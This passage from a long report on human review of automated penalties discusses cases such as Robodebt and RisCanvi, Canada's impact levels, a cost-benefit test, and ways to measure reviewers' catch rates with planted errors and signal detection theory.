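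His second claim fits several of the field records well. At Cigna, a doctor's signature on the denial letter gave patients the impression that their claims had been medically reviewed. AlgorithmWatch reports that a prisoner in Catalonia would find it very difficult to challenge a RisCanvi rating because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker. The presence of staff who agree with the tool at least 95 per cent of the time thus protects it from scrutiny. The Spanish law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 of the GDPR has "a big hole" for such cases, because the rating influences the decision without binding anyone.

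The order in which Michigan reviewed its findings is also consistent with Green's concern. The state started with the fully automated findings in 2016 and did not review most of those with staff involvement until 2017. That was a reasonable priority, given the error rates. But thousands of people whose cases an investigator had handled waited longer for a review, and nearly half of those cases needed correction.

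*El Estado algorítmico* is a qualitative study of RisCanvi and a Spanish police tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence. It concludes that the AI Act's duty of human oversight is ineffective in practice and calls for a "reserve of humanity", a set of decisions that the law would keep for people. The study draws on legal sources, technical assessments and official documents rather than tests of reviewers, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. It is therefore better evidence of weaknesses in existing oversight than of how the Act will work.

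Green does not propose abolishing human review, and his argument does not imply it. In Michigan, findings made by the computer alone were wrong far more often than those an investigator had also handled, although the state's figures cannot show how much of the difference was due to the investigators. But an organisation that defends an automated penalty by pointing to its reviewers should be able to show how many wrong penalties they stop. The override rates in Poland and Catalonia cannot show this. Nor can Michigan's re-examination of 62,784 cases, because the state published nothing about the accusations its investigators had rejected.

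## Choosing between prior review, review on request and no individual review

Where the law leaves a choice, an organisation can use prior review, review on request, or no individual review. Without individual review, it relies on a tested rule and occasional audits. In the EU, it can do this mainly for penalties too minor to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, because that article's exceptions generally require at least review on request.

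Reviewers catch some wrong penalties but miss many others, so confidence in human judgement alone does not justify prior review. The usual reasons for wanting a human decision support different kinds of review, and some are better reasons to test the rule than to check each case.

### Reasons to have a person decide

*Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (Binns, 2022) uses the term individual justice for assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Software assesses a case using features chosen by someone or learned by a model beforehand, so it cannot account for every circumstance. Even if the platform changes its formula to exclude waiting time at restaurants, the next courier may be late for a reason the formula does not cover, such as stopping to help an injured cyclist.

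This argument is convincing for penalties whose fairness depends on a person's reasons. But it assumes that the reviewer hears about the cyclist and is allowed to excuse the delay. Since the courier has to supply the missing fact, review on request may work as well as prior review if the platform can fully undo the penalty. Individual justice can also conflict with consistency, because one dispatcher may accept an excuse that another would reject.

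Some people object to even accurate automated penalties, because a machine that judges someone's conduct treats that person as a set of data. This objection from dignity is stronger for an accusation of fraud than for a parking fine. But having an official sign a penalty without reading the file is no more respectful than leaving the decision to software. The person accused can reasonably want somebody to listen and answer, so dignity is a better argument for a conversation before a dismissal than for an official silently checking 240 files a day.

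People also want someone to answer for the outcome. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that the person closest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. A dispatcher who approves suspensions did not choose the formula, the threshold of 70 or the two minutes allowed for each case. If the platform blames the dispatcher for a mistaken suspension, prior review has protected the managers who made those choices. The platform can avoid this by naming a manager who answers for the rule and can stop it. It can name one even for penalties that nobody reviews individually.

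Software can also repeat one mistake in thousands of cases, affecting everyone from the first day, whereas a clerk who misreads a rule harms only the people whose cases that clerk handles. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, describes how programmers can accidentally change the law when they translate it into code, and reports that Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 incorrect rules. Case reviewers might notice the same strange result recurring, but they might equally have learned the wrong rule from the same manual. Citron's concern is therefore mainly a reason to test rules before use and to monitor their results.

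### Reasons to leave the decision to software

Levitina lists speed, scale and fewer human errors as advantages of automated decisions. A bad formula is still unfair when software applies it consistently, but the damage is easier to repair. Once the platform has corrected the formula, it can recalculate every old score overnight, whereas if ten dispatchers have each made different mistakes, someone has to reopen their cases one by one.

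Fast decisions can benefit the person penalised as well as the organisation, since an employee who waits three weeks to learn whether a warning will follow spends that time worrying. Cost is also a legitimate concern, because money a public authority spends on staff to check parking fines is not available for answering appeals about benefits.

Human reviewers can bring their own biases into a fair process, as participants did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. A dispatcher who knows some couriers personally may believe their excuses more readily than strangers'. The platform should therefore check whether cancellations favour particular groups before treating each one as a corrected error.

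Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines several justifications for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. He proposes instead a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a fraud score is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 of every 100 drivers with a score of 90 per cent committed fraud. Huq's proposed right is also meant to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

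Huq's proposal suits penalties that depend on facts someone can check later, such as whether a car stood in a bus lane. It is harder to apply to a cancelled trip, because nobody may ever learn what the driver intended. Even with good calibration, ten drivers in that group of 100 would be innocent and would still need a way to clear themselves. Above all, an organisation has to measure its error rate before it can claim to meet his standard.

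### Robodebt and the removal of individual checks

Australia's Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme and began it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The claims went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the library record for the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The scheme compared the income people had reported with tax office data. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax data often gave only a yearly total. The software averaged that total over all the fortnights, much as Michigan's agency did with quarterly wages, and treated any excess over the reported income as a sign of overpayment.

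Suppose a student received a benefit from July to December and earned nothing, then started a job in January and earned A$26,000 by the end of June, when the Australian tax year ends. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, although every report was true. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explained in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, are unlikely to have stable earnings through the year.

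Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. The department should have established what a person had earned in each fortnight before raising a debt from averaged income, but instead the recipient had to disprove the averaged figure. Someone who received a notice in 2016 could need payslips from 2010, perhaps from an employer that had since closed.

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or roughly A$2,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, which probably includes people who received a demand but paid nothing.

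*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA, reports that public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that month. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

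In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023) and found that it had made many people feel like criminals. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to uncover how such an unreliable method became part of a government scheme, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public interest.

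### Whether reviewers could have stopped an unlawful rule

Under Robodebt, an officer who received only the tax total and the averaged income could have checked the division and approved almost every debt. Michigan's investigators made a similar mistake with averaged wages. More staff doing the same check would have made Robodebt slower and more expensive without making it lawful.

But in the preface Holmes criticised averaging "without other evidence". An officer who had to obtain payslips before approving a debt would have seen that the student earned nothing until January, and would in effect have replaced the averaging with a proper calculation. The department could hardly have pursued hundreds of thousands of people this way with the same staff, so a real duty to check would also have limited the scheme's scale.

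Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals from benefit recipients, struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Several oversight bodies also held inquiries, but the scheme remained in place until 2019. A successful appeal helped only the person who brought it, and the software continued to average other recipients' incomes. The Royal Commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality, The New Daily reported.

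Individual review can therefore protect people from an unlawful rule only if reviewers may refuse to apply it, and it ends the rule only if someone has to act on their refusals. That duty to act matters more than the exact number of refusals that triggers it. The courier's platform could, for example, decide in advance that five successful appeals in a month for the same reason will suspend the deduction until a manager has examined the formula.

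### A test of costs and benefits

For a lawful rule that is sometimes wrong, a simple calculation can help. Prior review is worth its cost if

p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·L

On the left, p is the share of proposed penalties that are wrong, d is the catch rate, and H is the harm a wrong penalty does. Their product is the average harm that one review prevents. On the right, c is the cost of a review, f is the share of correct penalties that reviewers cancel by mistake, and L is the loss from each mistaken cancellation.

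The figures in this example are invented. An authority plans to send 10,000 notices, of which 3 per cent, or 300, are wrong. Reviewing all 10,000 at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours. At EUR 40 per hour of staff time, that costs EUR 40,000, or EUR 4 per notice. Reviewers also wrongly cancel 1 per cent of the 9,700 correct notices, at a loss of EUR 50 each, which adds EUR 4,850. The table compares two rates at which reviewers might catch wrong notices, assuming each wrong notice does EUR 500 of harm.

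| | Catch rate 20% | Catch rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong penalties stopped | 60 | 240 |
| Wrong penalties that take effect | 240 | 60 |
| Staff hours per wrong penalty stopped | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Harm prevented | EUR 30,000 | EUR 120,000 |
| Total cost | EUR 44,850 | EUR 44,850 |
| Harm per wrong penalty above which review pays | About EUR 748 | About EUR 187 |

The same 1,000 hours are a good investment only at the higher catch rate. Spending more time per case may help. Twelve minutes per case would double the staff cost, but if it raised the catch rate from 20 to 50 per cent, review would pay for itself once the harm exceeded about EUR 566.

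The authority should also compare review with improving the rule. If better data reduced the share of wrong notices from 3 to 1 per cent, it would prevent 200 wrong penalties without any review. Prior review that caught 80 per cent of the remaining errors would then be worth its cost only if each error did more than about EUR 562 of harm.

The table compares prior review with no review at all. If people can ask for a review afterwards, H should include only the harm that remains after it. For example, if 40 per cent of those wrongly penalised succeed on request and recover 90 per cent of their loss, later review repairs 36 per cent of the total harm and reduces the average harm from EUR 500 to EUR 320. Prior review at the higher catch rate would still prevent EUR 76,800 of harm and be worthwhile. A refund repairs most of the harm from a small fine, but much less of the harm from lost shifts.

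The formula needs accurate inputs, but few organisations know p or d before they have tested their system and their reviewers. An organisation may also be tempted to leave H out, because it pays for the reviews while someone else suffers the wrong penalties. Even an accurate average can hide extreme cases, including harm that no sum in euros can represent. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

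The calculation leaves out other effects. Prior review delays correct penalties, which matters if a fraudster can use the time. It can also reveal a fault in the rule and so prevent errors in cases that no reviewer sees. The calculation also leaves out the value of being heard, and it cannot justify an unlawful penalty or excuse an organisation from a review that the law requires.

### Canada's four levels

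Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to decide how much human involvement a system needs. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and took its current form on 24 June 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultancy Button says existing systems had to comply by 24 June 2026.

Departments must complete the questionnaire when they begin to design a system and again before they put it into use. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and 41 about protective measures are worth up to 77. A department that scores at least 80 per cent on protective measures may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The resulting risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

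| Level | Score | Likely effects | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and easily reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | As for Level I |
| III | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse and possibly lasting | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and permanent | As for Level III |

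The last column follows the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat's draft for the latest revision, kept this division. In the current assessment tool, human involvement also increases with the level. The draft also proposed that staff at Levels I and II take part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions. Under the draft, departments would also have to record complaints and overrides and use them to correct problems. In Australia, such a duty could have made the tribunal's decisions a reason to re-examine the averaging rule. Anyone applying the directive should check the exact wording in the adopted text.

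The scoring has weaknesses. Suppose a system for cutting benefits has a risk score of 90, or 53 per cent, putting it in Level III. If the department scores 62 of the 77 points for protective measures, it may reduce the risk score to 76.5, or 45 per cent. The system then falls to Level II, where software may make the final decision, although losing the benefit is just as serious for the claimant. Questions about impact account for only 52 of the 169 risk points, so a system with the maximum impact score could stay in Level II if it scored low elsewhere. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the right one, so not knowing about a risk can lower a system's level.

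Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, said in evidence recorded by openparliament.ca that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet for each level, but nobody had developed one. A department could therefore know that a person must make the final decision, but not how thorough that person has to be.

The directive applies even if an official makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid it by having someone approve the output. It does not cover private employers or platforms, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency. The directive also does not cover plain calculations or simple criteria set out in law, so a fixed late charge would probably be exempt, but a score for the likelihood of fraud would not.

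Departments must also consult their lawyers from the concept stage, whatever the level. If officials follow the advice, this is a more promising safeguard than case review for a rule like Robodebt's, because it comes before the first notice goes out.

### Five penalties and the review they need

The EDPS (2026) likewise accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses and asks for more formal and robust processes where the risk to people is high. Good starting points are how serious a penalty is and how fully a later correction can repair it. The cost test can then help in doubtful cases. The courier who lost first choice of shifts was losing EUR 90 a week. With the invented figures above and a catch rate of 80 per cent, prior review of that penalty saves more than it costs once the loss would otherwise last a little over two weeks.

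All five penalties in the table are serious enough to need some individual review. The choices assume that the rule is lawful and that reviewers can recognise a wrong penalty.

| Penalty | Recommended review | Main reason | What could change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Review on request, if a law authorises automated fines | The amount is small and refundable, and the driver often holds the missing evidence | Repeated successful appeals about the same camera or sign; suspend those fines until someone has checked it |
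| Attendance warning | Prior review if it counts towards dismissal; otherwise review on request | A manager can ask about the absence before the warnings add up | California's SB 947 forbids relying solely on software for any disciplinary decision from July 2027 |
| Courier's lost shifts | Prior review | A later correction cannot return the lost evenings, and the Platform Work Directive may require a human decision | A loss of a day or two with full compensation, where national law allows automation |
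| Benefit cut | Prior review, after hearing the claimant | The claimant may need the money for rent or food, and official data may not show when they earned their income | A fixed adjustment that the law prescribes, based on facts the claimant has confirmed |
| Dismissal | Prior review with an interview; a person takes the decision | The loss is severe, and the reasons for someone's conduct matter | Nothing in ordinary employment; an urgent risk may justify a brief paid suspension while a person decides |

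## Designing and testing a review that can change the outcome

Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a reviewer can reliably stop wrong penalties only if four conditions hold. The reviewer needs causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the case and the system), self-control (the ability to act deliberately and stay attentive) and fitting intentions (the will to do the job properly). For example, a dispatcher with a complete file and every permission in the system is still a poor safeguard if they only want to clear the queue before the shift ends. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but an organisation can check each of its design choices against the four conditions.

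### Who reviews and what they may cancel

The reviewer should know the work behind the penalty. A dispatcher who has taken calls from restaurants knows which kitchens are slow on a Friday night, while an outside contractor with a manual may not. The manager who set the threshold for penalties is a poor choice, because each penalty they cancel suggests that they set it wrong. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, asks for qualified and independent reviewers who can influence senior decisions.

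Reviewers should be able to cancel a penalty without permission, because if only cancellations need a manager's signature, approving a penalty is always quicker. Some managers will want to sign off every cancellation in case a reviewer excuses a friend or believes a lie. The platform can instead guard against favouritism by checking a random sample of approvals and cancellations afterwards.

Real authority may also affect how reviewers see their task. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment using a drone crash scenario. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured people's perceptions, so it does not prove that more authority leads to fewer wrong penalties.

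*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have good intentions. One inexpensive step is to tell dispatchers what happened to their cases, so that they can learn from the mistake when a courier wins an appeal.

### What reviewers see, and when they see the score

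*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides successful monitoring into three steps: the relevant information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and the reviewer must interpret it correctly. A failure at any step could leave the courier's delay at the restaurant unrecognised. The app may not record when the courier arrived, it may record the time on a screen that dispatchers rarely open, or a dispatcher may see the twenty-minute gap and assume that the courier took a break.

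The file should therefore contain the original records and evidence that the software did not use. For a suspension, that would include the restaurant's handover times, the route, messages between the courier and customers, and earlier penalties that were cancelled. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the authority's final guidance, published in July 2025, requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. An explanation of the score is useful but cannot replace this evidence. Gaube and colleagues note that explanations do not guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably.

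The file should also include the courier's own account. When the software proposes a suspension, the app could list the late deliveries, ask what happened, allow 48 hours for an answer and give a telephone number for people who prefer to talk. Some couriers will invent excuses, but the dispatcher can check many of their claims against the restaurant's log. Silence should not count as an admission, because the courier may be ill or may not have seen the message.

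It is harder to decide whether reviewers should judge the case before they see the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score did not make participants' decisions more accurate. Participants kept their judgements close to the score, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. This is a reason to show the score late, but participants in Portela and colleagues' study made their own prediction first and still moved towards the algorithm's.

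Even with the score hidden, the dispatcher also knows that the software has found fault with the courier if every file in the queue is a proposed suspension. The platform could mix in some files that the software did not flag, though this would add work. It could start cautiously by hiding the score in a random half of cases until the dispatcher has recorded a provisional decision, and then compare how many known errors dispatchers catch in each half.

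### Time, reasons and a second opinion

The ICO asks for a "manageable caseload" in its toolkit but gives no number. An organisation can find its own by asking experienced reviewers to handle 30 varied cases without a time limit and measuring how long they take. It should plan for slow cases as well as typical ones, because a hurried reviewer is most likely to give up on a complicated file. Gaube and colleagues warn that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. Breaks and a change of task during the shift are sensible precautions, though this research does not establish a daily case limit.

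Reviewers should write a reason whether they approve or cancel a penalty, so that both decisions take the same effort. A useful reason refers to something in the file, such as "Three late arrivals confirmed, no restaurant delay over five minutes, courier gave no explanation", which takes perhaps two minutes to check and write. "Data reviewed, penalty appropriate" takes two seconds and would fit any case. Tick boxes make reasons easier to analyse, but the form should also leave room for facts that nobody anticipated.

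A second reviewer is most useful for severe penalties, extreme scores that may come from faulty data, and cases where the courier disputes a decisive fact. A random share of the remaining cases should also get a second review. Sending only cancellations to a second reviewer would in effect restore the signature requirement.

Suppose each reviewer catches 24 per cent of wrong penalties and wrongly cancels 2 per cent of sound ones. If two reviewers work independently and either can cancel a penalty, together they catch about 42 per cent of the wrong ones but also cancel about 4 per cent of the sound ones. The second reviewer helps less if both tend to miss the same errors, for example because the file doesn't record the restaurant's delay.

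Two reviewers may also rely on each other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process, they found that having two designated overseers risked diffusing responsibility. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first decision, as in the AI Act's separate checks of biometric matches, and a named person should settle disagreements.

### Whether the penalty waits

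The organisation should normally delay the penalty until after the review, because a later correction cannot return lost shifts. In an emergency, it should look for a smaller measure that stops the damage, such as delaying one suspicious payout while the courier keeps working, though this also needs a legal basis.

The organisation must also decide what happens if nobody reviews the case in time. If the penalty takes effect automatically after 72 hours, some penalties will be imposed without human review when the dispatchers are busy. If the proposal lapses instead, the platform will miss some justified suspensions when it is short of staff, which gives managers a reason to hire enough dispatchers.

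### Staffing the courier platform

The platform's software proposes 1,000 suspensions a month. Ten minutes per case covers reading and writing, but not talking to couriers or getting a second opinion. The times in this table are invented, and a real platform would take them from its own trial.

| Task | Minutes | Share of cases | Average per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the delivery records | 5 | 100% | 5 |
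| Check restaurant times, route and messages | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Write the reason | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| Speak to the courier | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Second review | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 14.5 |

Reviewing 1,000 proposals a month at 14.5 minutes each takes about 242 hours. If breaks, handovers and messages leave six hours of an eight-hour shift for cases, a dispatcher can review about 25 a day. A full-time dispatcher who works 18 shifts a month, after leave and training, has 108 hours for reviews. The platform needs about 2.2 full-time posts, or three people to provide cover seven days a week. A dispatcher who received 240 proposals in one shift would need nine colleagues to help review them.

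An average day brings 33 proposals, but a Saturday might bring 60, which is enough work for three dispatchers. If only two are on duty, about ten cases have to wait until Sunday. The platform should put in writing beforehand that excess cases will wait, because the easiest response to a long queue is to spend less time on each case. It can also reduce the number of proposals. If excluding restaurant delays from the formula cut them to 800 a month, 1.8 posts would be enough.

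### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84 per cent of UK organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs, and 67 per cent reported significant checking. These self-reports cannot establish whether anyone catches errors.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways to check whether human oversight meets legal requirements. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that reviewers received training and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, reviewers work on cases that include errors, and the tester counts how many errors they catch. Checklists take less time and expertise, but an ineffective review may pass. Empirical test results may not apply in other settings. The paper suggests combining the two methods, for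 example by testing empirically where a checklist gives no clear result.

A checklist is adequate for some questions. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for instance, includes a check that a human operator can take control of the system at any time. To test this on the platform, a tester could cancel a trial suspension and check the next morning whether the account is still open. Only a test of the dispatchers themselves can show whether they would have cancelled it.

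To run that test, the organisation plants cases with known errors in the normal queue. The ICO's toolkit lists something similar, "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information, among its optional measures. The platform could proceed as follows:

1. Choose closed cases in which the evidence clearly justified a suspension, and replace the names and other identifying details.
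2. Introduce one error into each copy, such as an impossible delivery time. Record what the error is and which evidence reveals it.
3. Attach each copy to a fictitious courier account, with a hidden marker that blocks suspensions, messages and changes to pay.
4. Send a few copies through the system before the test to confirm that nothing reaches a real courier.
5. Add about five a week to the queue, at irregular times, and count how many the dispatchers cancel for the right reason.
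6. Remove the planted cases from performance figures and from any data that will train the software.

Dispatchers should know that the platform runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. Managers should use the results to improve the process. If they use them to discipline individuals, dispatchers may start cancelling any penalty that looks odd.

Suppose the platform plants 50 errors over ten weeks and dispatchers catch 12, or 24 per cent. With only 50 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 14 to 37 per cent. Even at the upper end, dispatchers would miss most wrong suspensions. Breaking the results down by type of error is more informative than the total.

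| Planted error | Planted | Caught | What the platform finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible delivery time | 15 | 9 | Some dispatchers did not open the original times |
| Delay at the restaurant | 20 | 3 | The handover time was on a separate screen |
| Delivery by another courier | 15 | 0 | The file did not show who had accepted the order |

No dispatcher could have caught the third type of error, so more training would not help with it. The result also depends on the mix of planted errors. If the platform had planted 50 impossible delivery times, dispatchers might have caught 30, and the review would have looked much better. The planted errors should resemble those in real cases, and the platform can learn what those are from appeals and from reviewing past decisions again.

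If 3 per cent of real proposals are wrong, planting five errors a week also raises the share of wrong proposals in the queue to about 5 per cent. People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, so the test may slightly overstate how well dispatchers catch errors in ordinary weeks.

### Reviewing a random sample again

To estimate how many real proposals are wrong, which planted cases cannot show, the organisation draws a random sample of past proposals, both approved and cancelled, and has experienced reviewers decide them again. This re-review is blind if the reviewers see neither the score nor the first decision.

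Suppose the platform samples 515 proposals and its re-reviewers judge 15 wrong, or about 3 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 2 and 5 per cent. The dispatchers had cancelled 10 of the 500 sound proposals, or 2 per cent. At 20 minutes a case, re-reviewing the sample takes about 172 hours, so a platform of this size might do it once a year.

The sample contains only 15 wrong proposals, too few to measure the catch rate precisely. The platform would have to review almost 1,700 randomly sampled cases to find 50, so planted cases are worth the trouble.

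Re-reviewers also make mistakes, and they cannot find facts that nobody recorded. The platform can reduce both problems by having two people judge each case separately and by calling the courier in some cases. Re-reviewed cases, unlike planted ones, involve real people, so if a re-review shows that a suspension was wrong, the platform should lift it and compensate the courier without waiting for a complaint.

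Together, the two tests show errors that the override rate does not. Over ten months, the software proposes 10,000 suspensions, of which 300 are wrong and 9,700 are sound. Dispatchers cancel 72 of the wrong ones and 194 of the sound ones, 266 in all, for an override rate of about 2.7 per cent. Almost three in four of these overrides cancel a sound penalty, but a manager who saw only the total could easily take them all for corrected errors. The other 228 wrong suspensions take effect.

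### Telling better judgement from more cancellations

A reviewer can catch more wrong penalties just by cancelling more penalties. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this tendency from skill at spotting errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error when they think they see evidence of one.

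Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), follows from the catch rate and the share of sound penalties that reviewers wrongly cancel:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong cancellation rate)

Here, z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, as the spreadsheet function NORM.S.INV does. For 24 per cent, z is −0.706, and for 2 per cent it is −2.054, so d′ is about 1.35. Reviewers who cancelled at random would cancel the same share of wrong and sound penalties, so their d′ would be 0. There were few planted cases, so the true d′ could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.7, even if the 2 per cent were exact.

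The table compares two ways to improve the result for the 10,000 proposals. Dispatchers could cancel more readily with the same evidence, or they could get better evidence.

| | First test | Cancelling more readily | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 24% | 53% | 60% |
| Sound penalties cancelled | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Wrong penalties stopped | 72 | 158 | 180 |
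| Sound penalties cancelled | 194 | 970 | 194 |
| Override rate | 2.7% | 11.3% | 3.7% |

Reviewers who cancel more readily stop 86 more wrong suspensions, but they also cancel 776 more that couriers deserved, or about nine for each error stopped. This could still be justified if a wrong suspension does far more harm than an unjustified cancellation. With better evidence, reviewers stop even more errors without cancelling more deserved suspensions, although the override rate rises by only one percentage point.

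d′ is most useful for comparing the same review before and after a change. No value of d′ shows that a review is good enough, and the calculation assumes that the evidence in sound and wrong cases follows bell curves of equal width, which is at best an approximation. Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, but the organisation must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which cases count as errors.

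### Warning signs in the logs

Planted tests happen occasionally, while logs accumulate every day. They cannot prove that a review works, but they can show where to look.

| Pattern | Possible harmless explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Many approvals within seconds | The dispatcher read the file earlier | Compare with the time needed to read the shortest file |
| The same reason in case after case | A standard phrase for a common situation | Ask for the fact behind the phrase in ten recent cases |
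| Dispatchers have almost identical override rates every month | Similar cases and good training | Check for a quota or an unwritten rule |
| The override rate falls as the number of cases rises | Busy days bring more clear-cut cases | Plant the same errors on quiet and busy days |
| Dispatchers seldom open files with very low scores | None, if each courier should get a review | Have someone review those cases again |

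Average review times can hide rapid approvals. If a dispatcher approves 20 cases in five seconds each and spends a total of one hour on another five, the average is about two and a half minutes. The platform should therefore check the share of cases decided in less than a minimum reading time. A long review time doesn't prove care, because the file may have been open during lunch.

If three dispatchers each handle 333 proposals a month and cancel 2.7 per cent on average, each will cancel about nine a month, but chance alone can produce anything from three to fifteen. One unusual month is therefore a poor reason to confront a dispatcher. If all three cancel exactly nine every month, that is worth investigating, because their counts should vary by chance.

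### Records for a regulator or court

The 2023 Uber judgment shows why an organisation needs records of individual decisions as well as of its general procedure. For each penalty, it should be able to produce:

- the data, the score and the version of the rule that applied on that day
- the evidence the reviewer opened, and when
- what the person said, or how the organisation tried to reach them
- the reviewer's name, decision and reasons, with any second opinion
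- the time at which the penalty took effect.

The log should record the times automatically, since a reviewer who fills them in later may be reconstructing events.

For the process as a whole, an organisation following the ICO's toolkit should have a documented test plan that sets out the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. It should also log overrides with reasons and report test results to senior management. Training records, workloads and job descriptions can show that reviewers had the competence, time and authority they needed. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that organisations can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight. A target dated before the test is much harder to explain away. An organisation should also keep the results of failed tests and a record of what it changed afterwards.

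### When the test fails

The cost test can set a minimum catch rate. Suppose a review costs EUR 13, a wrong two-week suspension does EUR 1,000 of harm, and cancelling a sound one costs the platform EUR 50. With the error rates above, the review is worth its cost only if it catches about 47 per cent or more of wrong suspensions. The platform's rate of 24 per cent is far too low, and so is the upper end of the interval, 37 per cent. The target should be well above 47 per cent, because at that rate more than half of the wrong suspensions would still take effect.

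While the platform looks for the cause, it should stop issuing suspensions that depend on the evidence dispatchers missed. The ICO's toolkit suggests preparing a fallback, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long it can replace the system.

Repairing the review makes sense if the decisive evidence exists and dispatchers could use it. On this platform, the main screen should show the handover time, and the file must show who accepted each order. The platform should then plant 50 new errors. If dispatchers catch 30, the catch rate is 60 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 46 to 72 per cent. That interval does not overlap with the first result, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The platform should repeat the test after a major software update or when much of the team has changed.

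If the same error keeps coming back, it is better to change the system. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) treats regular reversals of challenged decisions as a possible sign of a fault in the system. If most of the 15 wrong proposals in the re-review came from slow restaurants, the platform should remove waiting time from the formula rather than ask dispatchers to look for restaurant delays 1,000 times a month. Dispatchers seldom have the power to make this change. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system, and their framework lets people who oversee outputs report problems they cannot solve to those who oversee the system. The platform therefore needs a named person who must answer such reports.

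Some penalties should end. If a platform suspends couriers for cancelling trips dishonestly, but usually can't tell from its records or a conversation whether a courier was dishonest, a better review screen will not help. The platform could still suspend couriers when it has stronger evidence, such as repeated claims for deliveries that never took place.

Whichever remedy it chooses, the platform also has to deal with the 228 wrong suspensions that its dispatchers let through. It does not know which ones they are, but the planted test suggests that they probably involve long waits at restaurants or orders that another courier accepted. It can search past cases for these features and review those cases first.

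## Notice, reasons and appeal after the penalty

Even a review that has passed its tests misses some wrong penalties. The person penalised may spot the error at once, but can get it corrected only after learning about the penalty, understanding the reason and reaching someone who can reverse it. Several EU laws help with these steps, and they apply to different penalties.

### Reaching someone who can change the outcome

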